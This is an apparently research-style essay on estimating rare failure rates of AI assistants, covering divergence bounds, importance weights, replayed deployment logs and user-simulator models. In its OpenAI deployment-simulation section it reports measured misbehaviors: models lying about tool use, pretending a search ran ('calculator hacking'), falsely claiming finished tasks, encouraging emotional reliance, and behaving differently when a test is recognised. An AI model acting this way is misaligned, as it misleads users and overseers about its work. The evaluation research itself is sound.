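Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If it is 0.0016, R and R̂ differ by at most 0.0016, or 1,600 per million. An estimate of 5.9 per million therefore leaves R anywhere from zero to 1,606 per million. The bound limits the absolute error, but the relative error is usually what matters for rare events, as Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013) note in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*.

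The chi-square divergence squares the differences and divides them by the probability:

χ² = Σ (p(h) − p̂(h))²/p̂(h).

The error in the failure rate is R − R̂ = Σ p̂(h) × [p(h)/p̂(h) − 1] × f(h). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that an average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average square of the bracket under p-hat is χ². The average square of f is at most R̂, because f is never above 1. Dividing by R̂ gives

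|R − R̂|/R̂ ≤ √(χ²/R̂).

Swapping p and p-hat throughout gives the error relative to R. In the example, χ² is 0.0033, so the bound allows an error of 23.6 times the estimate and a true rate of up to 146 per million. If the failure is 100 times rarer, the bound allows a relative error 10 times as large. Dupuis and colleagues find the same scaling in a classical bound on sensitivity to parameters, and call that bound "rather useless" for rare events.

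Much of this slack comes from replacing the average of f² with R̂, which allows for the assistant failing every time on a few histories. The average of f² is the probability that two independent replies to the same history both fail, so an evaluator can estimate it by running each test twice. In the example, using its true value lowers the limit from 146 to 14.1 per million, just above the real rate. The bound is this tight only because the errors in p-hat and the failures are concentrated in the same group, and computing it still requires χ², which depends on the unknown p.

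The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(p/p̂) over real histories. Language models in effect minimize it when they learn to predict text, so it is a natural measure of how well a user model fits. In the example it is about 0.0009 nats (units of the natural logarithm). A divergence this small is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 294 per million, because a large error on a very rare history barely changes the average of the logarithms.

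Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, explain what has to replace it. For ordinary averages it is enough to control the mean of the log-ratio, but for rare events one has to control all its moments. Rényi divergences do this. For any order α above 1, define

M(α) = Σ p̂(h) × [p(h)/p̂(h)]^α.

The Rényi divergence of order α is log M(α) divided by α − 1, although the papers on rare events also divide by α. Hölder's inequality generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz to other powers. Applied to R = Σ p̂(h) × [p(h)/p̂(h)] × f(h), it gives

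R ≤ M(α)^(1/α) × R̂^(1 − 1/α).

Atar and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds of this kind for any event, and Dupuis and colleagues worked out the best choice of α. Machine learning researchers developed similar tools separately. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, bound a predictor's loss on a new population when only approximate distributions are available. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018) applies Hölder's inequality to expected losses in the same way.

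The exponent on R̂ determines how useful the bound is. At order 2, R̂ enters as a square root, so an estimate 100 times smaller lowers the limit only tenfold. Higher orders bring the exponent closer to 1, but M(α) then depends more and more on the histories that p-hat underestimates most. In the example, the limit on the true rate is 2,439 per million at order 2, 124 at order 4 and 42 at order 10. (Order 2 does worse than the chi-square bound, although both use the same divergence, because Hölder's inequality here limits the whole rate and not just the error.)

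As α goes to infinity, the bound becomes

R ≤ R̂ × the largest value of p(h)/p̂(h).

The bias identity with p and p̂ exchanged shows that R/R̂ is an average of p/p̂, so it lies between the smallest and largest values of p/p̂. In the example, these are 0.92 and 5 (for users with both traits), so the true rate is between 5.4 and 29.7 per million. This is the only bound here that limits the error to a fixed factor however rare the failure is, and sensitivity intervals for R are based on it.

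The largest-ratio bound is much cruder than the best Rényi bound for common events, as Dupuis and colleagues say, but their theory also implies that the two coincide for sufficiently rare events when the ratio has a maximum. In the example, they coincide when the failure rate under p-hat is below 200 per million, which is the share of users with both traits under p-hat. Any failure that rare could occur entirely within that group, and its true rate would then be exactly five times the estimate. The bounds have to allow for this case because they apply to every event of a given rarity.

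The next table gives the highest true rate that each measure allows in the example. For comparison, the middle column shows the results for a behavior that occurs in 10% of conversations under p-hat, with the same two densities.

| What the evaluator knows | Limit if the estimate is 10% | Limit if the estimate is 5.9 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, 0.0016 | 10.2% | 1,606 per million |
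| KL divergence, 0.0009 nats | 11.3% | 294 per million |
| Chi-square divergence, 0.0033 | 11.7% | 146 per million |
| All Rényi divergences | 17.4% | 29.7 per million |
| Largest ratio, 5 | 50% | 29.7 per million |

The measures that work best for the common behavior are the worst for the rare one. Birrell and colleagues find the same reversal between the KL and Rényi bounds. In each of their comparisons, the Rényi bound is tighter when the event is rare enough. They recommend computing both bounds and using the smaller, which takes little extra work.

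These numbers assume that the evaluator knows the exact divergence. With real conversations, the divergence may also be too large to give a useful bound. Dupuis and colleagues show that their upper limit on the true rate rises to 100% if the KL divergence exceeds −log R̂, which is 13.8 nats for an estimated rate of one in a million. If users write 1,000 tokens over a long conversation, a user model reaches that threshold when its divergence from real users averages only 0.014 nats per token.

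The largest ratio may not be finite either. Suppose a score for how distressed a user sounds follows a normal distribution, and the assistant fails only above a high threshold. The evaluator gets the mean right but estimates the standard deviation as 1 when it is 1.5. If one history in a million lies above the threshold under p-hat, about one in 1,300 does in real use. The KL divergence is only 0.22 nats, but every Rényi divergence of order 1.8 or higher is infinite, and so is chi-square, by the formula that Atar and colleagues give for normal distributions.

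Data from the tail would reveal such an error, but a sample of ordinary size contains little such data. Birrell and colleagues illustrate this with failure times for 124 lithium-ion batteries, where only a few observations provide information about very early failures. In the four-group example, 1,000 logged conversations would contain, on average, one from a user with both traits.

### Errors that multiply over turns

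The probability of a history contains one factor for every user turn, so p̂/p is the product of the ratios at each turn. Suppose the assistant fails only after a user has asked for reassurance 20 times in a row. Real users ask again with probability 0.5 at each turn, but the user model uses 0.45, which is 10% too low. The whole sequence then has a probability of about 1 in 8.6 million under the model, compared with a true probability of about 1 in a million, a ratio of 0.9²⁰ = 0.12. By the bias identity, the estimated failure rate is also 12% of the true one.

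An evaluator checking one turn at a time could easily accept this user model. Its average run of requests is 1.8 instead of 2, and its KL divergence from real behavior is 0.005 nats per turn.

The error compounds because it has the same direction at every turn on the way to failure. Suppose instead that the user model's probability were 10% too high or 10% too low at random at each turn, independently of other turns and of whether the conversation ended in failure. The ratio p̂/p for a single history would still vary, but its average over failing histories would be 1, and the estimate would be unbiased. Such random errors are less worrying than a small but consistent tendency to make simulated users give up too early.

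Compounding also distorts which conversations appear to cause failures. Suppose half of all real failures come after two user turns and half after twenty, and the user model's probability for each user turn is 10% too low. The model then gives the short failing histories 81% of their true probability and the long ones 12%, so the estimated failure rate is 47% of the true rate. Long conversations appear to cause only 13% of failures instead of half. A developer might wrongly conclude that long conversations are fairly safe, because the user model gives the failing ones too little probability.

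*Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) proves a general bound for errors in the denominator. If the estimated probabilities are within a relative error δ of the true ones at each of H steps, the expected estimate is at most (1/(1 − δ))^H times the true value. With δ = 0.1 and H = 20, the bound is 8.2 times the true value. The paper also constructs an example with this exponential growth, a tree of yes-or-no choices with a single rewarded path, on which the estimated probability is too low by the same fraction at every step.

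An experiment in the same paper suggests that the problem also occurs outside the worst case. A simulated agent moved around a map for 15 steps, choosing among five actions at each, and the researchers estimated its action probabilities from recorded paths. Average absolute errors as small as 0.06 in those probabilities could lead to errors of more than 50% in the final estimate.

The largest-ratio bound compounds in the same way. If an evaluator can guarantee only that p/p̂ is between 1/1.1 and 1.1 at each turn, the true failure rate after 20 turns could be anywhere between 1/6.7 and 6.7 times the estimate. To keep the ratio for the whole history within a factor of two, the ratio at each turn would have to stay within about 3.5% of 1, which is difficult for a model that predicts what people will type next.

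### Good weights with a bad target

A wrong p-hat and uneven weights can each occur without the other. In QuantEcon's teaching example, the target is correct, but a badly suited sampling distribution makes the weights uneven. The estimator has infinite variance, yet it is unbiased and converges to the right answer. Its error shrinks slowly, like n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many draws. An even worse distribution requires 32 times as many. The unstable weights that Yang and colleagues warn about are the same kind of problem, because they come from differences between the proposal and a target that can be computed exactly. More samples or a better proposal would therefore help.

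Suppose an evaluator draws the test histories from p-hat, for example by letting a user simulator write every user turn. *The Wasserstein cost of Importance Sampling* (2026) points out that all the weights equal 1 when the sampling and target densities are the same. The effective sample size then equals the number of tests, which is its maximum. In the four-group example, the estimate would still converge to 5.9 per million. Diagnostics based on the weights compare p-hat with q, so they can't detect a difference between p-hat and p.

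Cancellation can hide an error without removing it. When a simulator's probabilities cancel from the weight, its mistakes still affect the estimated failure rate R̂, because the simulator determined which histories the assistant received. Cancelling a term is harmless only if the evaluator draws that part of the history from real use.

In one well-known case, estimating the density in the denominator improves importance sampling. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (2025) examines why replacing the true probabilities of an old decision rule with estimates from the same records can reduce the variance, and often the total error too. For example, if the evaluator assigns tests to the four groups at random and 26% fall in one group instead of the intended 25%, dividing by 26% corrects for the chance difference. Estimating p doesn't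 have this benefit, because the evaluator chose the test histories, so they carry no information about how often real users produce them.

Self-normalization doesn't solve the problem either, because it removes only a constant factor shared by all the weights. *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations* (2025) gives the example of Bayesian statistics, where this is enough because statisticians often know the target density exactly except for its normalizing constant.

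A misspecified p-hat has the wrong ratios between histories. The true group shares in the example are in the ratio 1 : 19 : 9 : 971, but the evaluator's are in the ratio 1 : 99 : 49 : 4,851. Multiplying all four of the evaluator's numbers by a constant can't turn them into the true ones. If p-hat puts no probability outside real use, the self-normalized estimate converges to R multiplied by

(average of p̂/p over failing deployment histories) / (average of p̂/p over all deployment histories).

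The denominator in self-normalization corrects an error that failing and ordinary histories share. In the example, the evaluator's four shares add up to 100%, so the denominator is already 1 and self-normalization leaves the estimate at 5.9 per million.

If an evaluator's scoring method lost 10% of the probability at every user turn, self-normalization would help somewhat. If all histories had 20 user turns, each would lose the same fraction of its probability, and the loss would cancel completely. But if most real histories have 2 user turns and the failures come after 20, the typical history keeps 81% of its probability and the failing ones keep 12%. The self-normalized estimate would then be about 15% of the true failure rate, compared with 12% without self-normalization.

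## Using logged conversations directly, without a density

An evaluator who has conversation logs can avoid the target density altogether. Logged histories are already draws from real use, so the evaluator can pick n of them at random, have the new assistant answer each one and count the failures. The estimate is

(1/n) Σ Fᵢ,

with no weights, because common kinds of history already appear in the log more often than rare ones.

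The drawback is that a log records past use. If p_old is the distribution that produced the log, the estimate converges to Σ p_old(h) f(h). By the bias identity, with p_old in place of p-hat, the estimated rate divided by the true rate is then the average of p_old/p over failing deployment histories. The evaluator doesn't need this ratio to compute the estimate, and a developer can measure its effect after release. A density model is worth building only if it does better than this simple method, and a model fitted to the same log starts with the same error.

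### Replaying a previous deployment

OpenAI calls its version of the method deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues describe in their June 2026 paper. They start by picking user turns uniformly at random from recent conversations with an existing model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen turn, which they call the *prefix*, and delete the rest. The candidate model then writes the next reply in an environment that resembles the real product. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehavior. A grader (GPT-5 Thinking, with a fixed prompt for each category of misbehavior) then labels every reply, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model.

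The candidate writes only one reply per conversation, because simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates in preliminary experiments. Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but a grader that misses half of all failures would do so both times, and the forecast would still look accurate.

Another advantage of real prefixes is that they rarely look like tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to tell evaluations from real use, classified at least 98.9% of conversations from each group of traditional evaluations as evaluations. It classified only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of those from simulated deployments that way. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently, which would change f as well as p.

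The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four releases of OpenAI's reasoning models, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each are with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All come from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, conversations with file attachments, and conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex.

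These exclusions change the target. If they removed 30% of replies, and those replies failed three times as often as the rest, the overall failure rate would be 1.6 times the rate in the remaining traffic. The check after release can't detect this difference because it uses the same subset of traffic as the forecast.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Williams and colleagues made forecasts for 20 categories of misbehavior by GPT-5.4. They registered the forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release, and registered a revised set on April 20 after making the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, so the revised forecasts were blind but not made entirely in advance. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

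The simulation was good at predicting whether a behavior would become more or less common. Over the three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%). Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI evaluation built from real prompts that had previously provoked misbehavior, got 7 right. Three of its six misses concerned extremism, where it found no failures in any release and so could not predict a change. For changes of any size, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. When the researchers added the categories that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, the simulation's accuracy for changes of at least 1.5 times was 84%.

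Forecasting the rates themselves is harder. The median error was a factor of 1.5, but OpenAI reports that the largest errors were roughly ten times larger. The next table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4 alongside the previous model's rates, per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Forecast by simulation | Previous model's rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
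| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation underestimated the rate of this behavior by a factor of 21.

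Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would not change. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. This scoring rule gives most weight to common behaviors, and without the fabricated-facts category, the total would have favored the simulation.

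The simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3of the other 9. The result in the first group is less impressive than it may seem, because a forecast of no change is certain to be off by at least that factor there, and a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will be in that group.

Some of the errors are small enough to be due to chance. If the forecast for delusions and mania used all 200,000 or so GPT-5.2 conversations, it came from about six flagged replies. With a true rate of 5.2 per 100,000, a count that low would occur about one time in ten. Chance can't explain the error for emotional reliance, where the forecast corresponds to about 21 flagged replies and the actual rate corresponds to 64.

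### How much of the error came from old histories

A forecast can go wrong because the prefixes come from an older deployment or because the test environment differs from the real product. To separate these two sources of error, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment. The difference between the rate in this test and the rate in real use is *environment error*, since the prefixes come from the right distribution. The difference between GPT-5.4's rates on GPT-5.2's prefixes and on its own is *prefix error*, since only the prefixes differ.

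The two ratios multiply to give the full error, so they can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other below. The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any of the 20 categories would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8 to the error on calculator hacking.

Prefix error directly measures target misspecification. It is the average of p_old/p from the bias identity, taken over GPT-5.4's failures in the test environment. It includes changes in what users write, differences between the two models' earlier replies, and chance. In the worked example, where the true rate is 13.8 per million, an error of up to a factor of 2.5 would put the estimate between 5.5 and 34.5 per million, which would be accurate enough for many decisions.

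The figure of 2.5 may not hold more widely. All but a few of these behaviors occur at least 5 times per 100,000 replies. A rarer failure may depend on a few unusual kinds of history, whose frequency can change much more between releases. If the environment suppressed most calculator hacking, the prefix error for that category reflects only the few cases that remained. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were also similar products, so the figure doesn't cover a release that adds major new abilities.

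Environment error is probably easier to reduce. The researchers suspect that most of it came from running the model through software that differed from the production software, a mismatch they have since corrected. Tools are a more lasting problem, because an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. For Codex, the team used another language model to simulate the tools. The simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of network services. A GPT-5.4-based judge was shown a real and a simulated continuation and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. When the simulator lacked the extra information, the figure was 11.6%.

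This test used about 120,000 conversations between OpenAI employees and Codex. Replaying them with the same model gave rates of misbehavior similar to the real ones. OpenAI has kept using the approach, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misbehavior from internal Codex traffic.

### Drift during a deployment

Usage also changes during a deployment. Williams and colleagues compared the variation in weekly misbehavior rates within the earlier deployments with the change in rates from one deployment to the next. The median variation was larger within deployments, and the change between deployments was larger only among the most variable quarter of cases. Some of the weekly variation comes from system prompt updates and other adjustments rather than from users.

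Some of it must also be chance. The GPT-5.2 sample has about 27,000 conversations per week, so a behavior with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear fewer than three times in a typical week.

The researchers drew prefixes from the whole of the earlier deployment to cover more kinds of use, but later concluded that the most recent weeks might have been better. A company with OpenAI's traffic can draw more conversations from those weeks, but a smaller developer loses precision by using only recent data. Keeping only the last of seven equally busy weeks, for example, multiplies the standard error by about 2.6. A density model fitted to logs involves the same choice, because its training window determines which period p-hat describes.

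### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay private logs, so Williams and colleagues tested WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations, as a substitute. The conversations come from people who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 and shared their chats in return for free access. The team regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production data. Using the WildChat forecasts to pick the better of two models gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

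Both averages include environment error, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the older conversations. The samples also use different units, since replaying only last replies counts each WildChat conversation once, whatever its length, while the production sample counts every turn equally.

The companion post *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) covers WildChat forecasts for five models and 19 categories, so its averages differ from the paper's. In its analysis, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. When the grader couldn't see the model's reasoning, as is usual for outside auditors, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from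 a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. For the three models in the paper, it rose from 2.5 to 3.1.

One reason such old conversations work may be that the mix of histories matters little when a failure depends more on the model than on the user. Calculator hacking by GPT-5.1 may be such a failure, since Sheahan and Carroll found it at a similar rate on WildChat and in real use.

Logged conversations are less useful for studying a failure that requires a particular kind of user or a long conversation. About 67% of the WildChat conversations in the sample had at most two user turns, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The sample therefore contains little evidence about an assistant that fails only after a user has asked for reassurance twenty times.

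### Failures too rare for a random sample

Replaying randomly chosen conversations from a log is still ordinary sampling, so measuring rare failures takes very many tests. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that comparing one pair of models with rare failures would take a few hundred thousand replies. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

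Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. One million replays would have only about a 10% chance of finding it. A 95% chance would take 30 million replays, and estimating the failure's rate to within 10% would take about a billion. If a million replays produce no failures, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 per million. As future work, Williams and colleagues suggest skewing the sample towards likely failures and then correcting for the skew.

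### Choosing from a log with known probabilities

An evaluator can do this without knowing p, provided that every test history comes from the log. Suppose the log contains N histories and the evaluator picks history i with probability πᵢ on each draw. In the plain average over the log, each history counts for 1/N, so its weight is 1/(Nπᵢ). With n draws, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ Fᵢ/(Nπᵢ).

On average this equals the failure rate on the log. The evaluator chose the selection probabilities πᵢ, so they know them exactly. They don't need to know how likely a user was to write any of these histories, because the log already reflects it.

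For example, suppose a classifier that needs little compute flags 10,000 of a million logged histories as risky. The assistant fails on 1 in 1,000 of the flagged histories and 1 in a million of the rest, so the failure rate on the log is about 11 per million. The evaluator makes 50,000 draws from each part. Each flagged history then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each of the others has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The draws from the flagged part should produce about 50 failures, while 100,000 uniform draws from the whole log would produce about one. A poor classifier would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it.

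Software testers use the same methods to estimate the failure rate on a large pool of test cases. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares several of them on language models for code. One method divides the pool into groups and selects more tests from groups where the observed failure rate or the uncertainty is high. Another selects cases with unequal probabilities and corrects for this with the Hájek estimator, which is what survey statisticians call the self-normalized estimator.

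The gain depends on being able to tell which histories are risky. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from people's long-term conversations with AI, uses two samples of user turns. The first is chosen without regard to whether answering requires memory of earlier conversations, and the second consists of turns that a simple rule flags as likely to need it. In the first sample, 3.4% of turns referred to something far back, close to the 3.7% found in a separate check of 11,369 messages. But the researchers found that the need for memory isn't predictable from a turn and the text around it. They report results separately for the two samples because the first is representative and the second has enough relevant cases to be informative.

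The evaluator can tilt the assistant's replies as well. Instead of waiting for the assistant to fail on a logged history, an altered copy B can write the reply, as in the method of Angell and colleagues. The weight is then

1/(Nπᵢ) × A(reply | hᵢ)/B(reply | hᵢ),

where A is the probability under the assistant being tested. Both factors are computable, so the evaluator can target risky histories and unsafe replies at once without a model of the user.

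Whether a log of conversations is enough depends on how the failures are distributed across histories. A failure rate of one in 10 million could mean that the assistant has a one-in-10-million chance of failing on every history. A log of any size would then contain relevant histories, and tilting the replies could measure the rate. But the same rate could also mean that the assistant always fails on one history in 10 million and never on the others. A log of a million histories would then have about a 90% chance of containing none of the histories that cause failures, in which case no choice of weights could recover the rate.

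The worked example with four groups of users lies between these extremes. A log of a million histories would contain about 1,000 from users with both traits, each with a failure probability of 1 in 100. Replaying each logged history once would give about 14 failures and a relative standard error of 27%. If the evaluator could measure the failure probability of every logged history precisely, the error would fall to about 2.3%. The remaining error comes from chance variation in which histories the log contains, so reducing it requires a larger log.

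### Extrapolating from the worst observed queries

When a sample is missing the worst histories, one option is to extrapolate from the worst ones it contains. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's failure probability f, which they call its elicitation probability, from the model's token probabilities or by sampling many replies. They convert f into a score, −log(−log f), and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least that high. They extend the line to predict the highest failure probability in a larger set of queries.

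The line implies that −log f for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries increases tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a failure probability of 1 in a million and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. The method would then predict 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

The researchers tested this on queries that a Claude model had written to elicit dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. They also forecast the probability that at least one query in a large set would succeed, which is more like the failure rate R because it depends on all the queries. With 1,000 initial queries, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution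 to all the scores, was off by 2.5 orders of magnitude.

This method doesn't need a density either, but it assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. That was true in the experiments, because the researchers randomly split one set of generated queries. It also assumes that the trend among the worst observed queries continues. In the worked example, a random sample of 900 conversations has a 41% chance of including nobody with both traits. The ten highest failure probabilities would then all be 1 in 10,000, with nothing to suggest that some users face a risk 100 times higher.

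### When new histories need a density

The other option is to write the missing histories. An evaluator might have a language model compose conversations with isolated users who keep asking for confirmation, or reword logged messages to make them riskier. These histories were never in the log, so they have no selection probability. Their weight is p(h)/q(h), so the evaluator needs to know how often real users would produce them.

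Counting how often each history appears in the log doesn't help much. Greetings and other short openings recur, but almost every longer history appears only once. The counts would give each history that appears once the same probability, 1/N, and would give zero to any history not in the log, even if it differed from a logged one by a single word.

The log can still reduce how much the evaluator has to estimate. Suppose the evaluator takes a logged conversation, removes the user's latest message and has a tilted model V write a replacement. The earlier text comes from real use, so its probability cancels, leaving

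w(h) = U(message | earlier text)/V(message | earlier text).

The evaluator can compute V exactly, so the only term left to estimate is U for this one message.

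## User-simulator language models as a source of probabilities

A language model that writes the user's side of a conversation can supply this missing term. An evaluator runs the model over a message, which someone else may have written, and records the probability the model assigns to each token given the text before it. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang, et al., 2026) defines a simulator's basic task as modeling the probability distribution of a person's next message, given the conversation so far and any context about the person.

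### How a simulator scores a history

The log-probability of the user's side of a history is

log Û(h) = Σ log P(x | all earlier text), summed over the user's tokens x.

The assistant's tokens belong to the earlier text but add no terms of their own, because the assistant under test supplies those probabilities.

Suppose a user replies "Are you sure?" and the simulator gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.02, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the marker that ends the message a probability of 0.8. The message has a probability of 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.0034, or a log-probability of −5.7. Without the end marker, the product would be the probability that a message starts with these words, which includes much longer messages.

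Users can also leave, so the simulator needs a token that ends the conversation. If it gives this token a probability of 0.3 after every reply, all possible next messages share the remaining 0.7. In a history with five user turns, the user has continued four times, which has a probability of 0.7^4, or about 0.24. The scores of the messages already include this factor. The score of a complete conversation also includes the log-probability of the ending token.

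### UserLM-8b

An evaluator can prompt an ordinary assistant to play a user, or train a model on what real users wrote. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, compared seven base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions of them tuned to follow instructions. The tuned models gave much higher probabilities per token to their own simulated messages than to real ones, while the base models gave similar probabilities to both. A correct density would also give similar probabilities to both, but so would some very bad ones, such as a model that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability.

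In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a base model, Llama3-8b, to write as a user, producing UserLM-8b. They started with the 478,498 English conversations in WildChat, removed near-duplicates, and split the rest by user so that nobody's conversations appeared in both the training and the test data. This left 343,951 conversations for training and 17,943 for testing.

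Naous and colleagues trained a user simulator by having a language model predict the user's turns in a conversation, instead of the assistant's turns as is normal for assistants. A conversation with K user turns gives K + 1 training examples, one for each user message and one for a special end-of-conversation token after the last reply. The simulator also receives an *intent*, a short summary of what the user wants, because it is hard to direct towards a task without one. GPT-4o wrote each intent after reading the whole conversation, with instructions to leave out specific details because the simulator would have repeated a fully detailed intent.

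The usual measure of fit is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to the same average uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. The next table shows perplexities on real user messages from the WildChat test set and PRISM, a separate dataset of 8,011 conversations. USP-8b is an earlier simulator trained on user messages from another source.

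| Model | WildChat, with intent | PRISM, with intent | WildChat, no intent | PRISM, no intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM-8b | 4.33 | 7.42 | 5.60 | 14.92 |
| UserLM-1b | 7.78 | 10.33 | 8.30 | 18.58 |
| USP-8b | 21.78 | 30.16 | 32.08 | 50.91 |
| Llama3-8b, prompted assistant | 21.40 | 36.29 | 26.19 | 40.25 |
| Llama3.2-1b, prompted assistant | 16.08 | 20.80 | 26.08 | 35.02 |
| Llama3-8b, base | 48.13 | 40.86 | 98.29 | 89.98 |
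| Llama3.2-1b, base | 29.09 | 53.54 | 37.68 | 84.00 |

UserLM-8b predicts real user messages far better than any prompted assistant that Naous and colleagues tested, even though they chose the prompt that gave the assistants the best perplexity on validation data. The larger prompted assistant did worse than the smaller one. On PRISM, UserLM-8b's advantage was greatest for the opening message.

The base models do worse here than the prompted assistants, which seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues' results. The discrepancy may be partly because Kang and colleagues scored only user turns after the first exchange, which leaves out opening messages.

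Newer simulators also fit user turns well. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) reports perplexities of 4.05, 3.33 and 3.30 for Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters trained on WildChat. Prompted Gemma3 assistants scored between 13 and 17. These numbers aren't comparable with UserLM's, because they cover only the second and later user turns and the models tokenize text differently.

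Both teams limited training sequences to 2,048 tokens. If replies average 300 tokens, a sequence can hold about six exchanges, so scoring a twenty-turn conversation requires extrapolating well beyond the training data.

### From perplexity to weights

The weight of a history depends on its total log-probability, so small differences per token add up. On real WildChat messages, UserLM-8b assigns each token a log-probability 0.59 nats higher, on average, than UserLM-1b does (the logarithm of their perplexity ratio, 7.78/4.33). For a history with 200 user tokens, the difference is about 117 nats, or a factor of about 10⁵¹ in probability. The same team trained both models on the same data with the same procedure, and either would be a plausible choice of user model.

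The next table converts this and other gaps in perplexity (all with intents) into typical factors of disagreement.

| Pair of simulators | Nats per token | Factor for a 15-token message | Factor for 200 user tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM-8b and prompted Llama3-8b, WildChat | 1.60 | 26 billion | 10¹³⁹ |
| UserLM-8b and UserLM-1b, WildChat | 0.59 | 6,600 | 10⁵¹ |
| UserLM-8b and UserLM-1b, PRISM | 0.33 | 140 | 10²⁹ |
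| Trained Gemma3 with 27 and 12 billion parameters, WildChat | 0.009 | 1.1 | 6 |

Even for the last pair in the table, the two models' probabilities for a particular history may differ much more than their averages do. One model may give some tokens a much higher probability than the other does, but these differences cancel in the averages if the reverse happens about as much elsewhere.

These factors don't measure error in the failure rate. Much of the disagreement may be about wording, such as "u sure?" versus "Are you sure?", that is unrelated to failure and so doesn't affect R̂. An evaluator who draws histories from either simulator and counts failures doesn't need these factors.

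Problems arise when the evaluator draws histories from one simulator and weights them by the other. If UserLM-8b described WildChat users perfectly, a typical real history with 200 user tokens would be about 10⁵¹ times less likely under UserLM-1b than under UserLM-8b. A proposal based on UserLM-1b would practically never produce the histories that should carry most of the weight, an extreme case of the under-coverage that Yang and colleagues warn about. Even for a single 15-token message, the typical factor is 6,600.

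Text-level weights are therefore usable only if target and proposal share most of their terms. The simplest way to ensure this is to use the same simulator for both and change only how often it does certain things. Suppose the simulator's next message at some point in a conversation asks for reassurance 4% of the time. In half of the tests, the evaluator generates messages until one asks for reassurance, and in the other half until one doesn't. Within each kind of message, every wording is as likely as before, so the wording probabilities cancel. The weights are 0.04/0.5 = 0.08 for messages that ask for reassurance and 0.96/0.5 = 1.92 for messages that don't.

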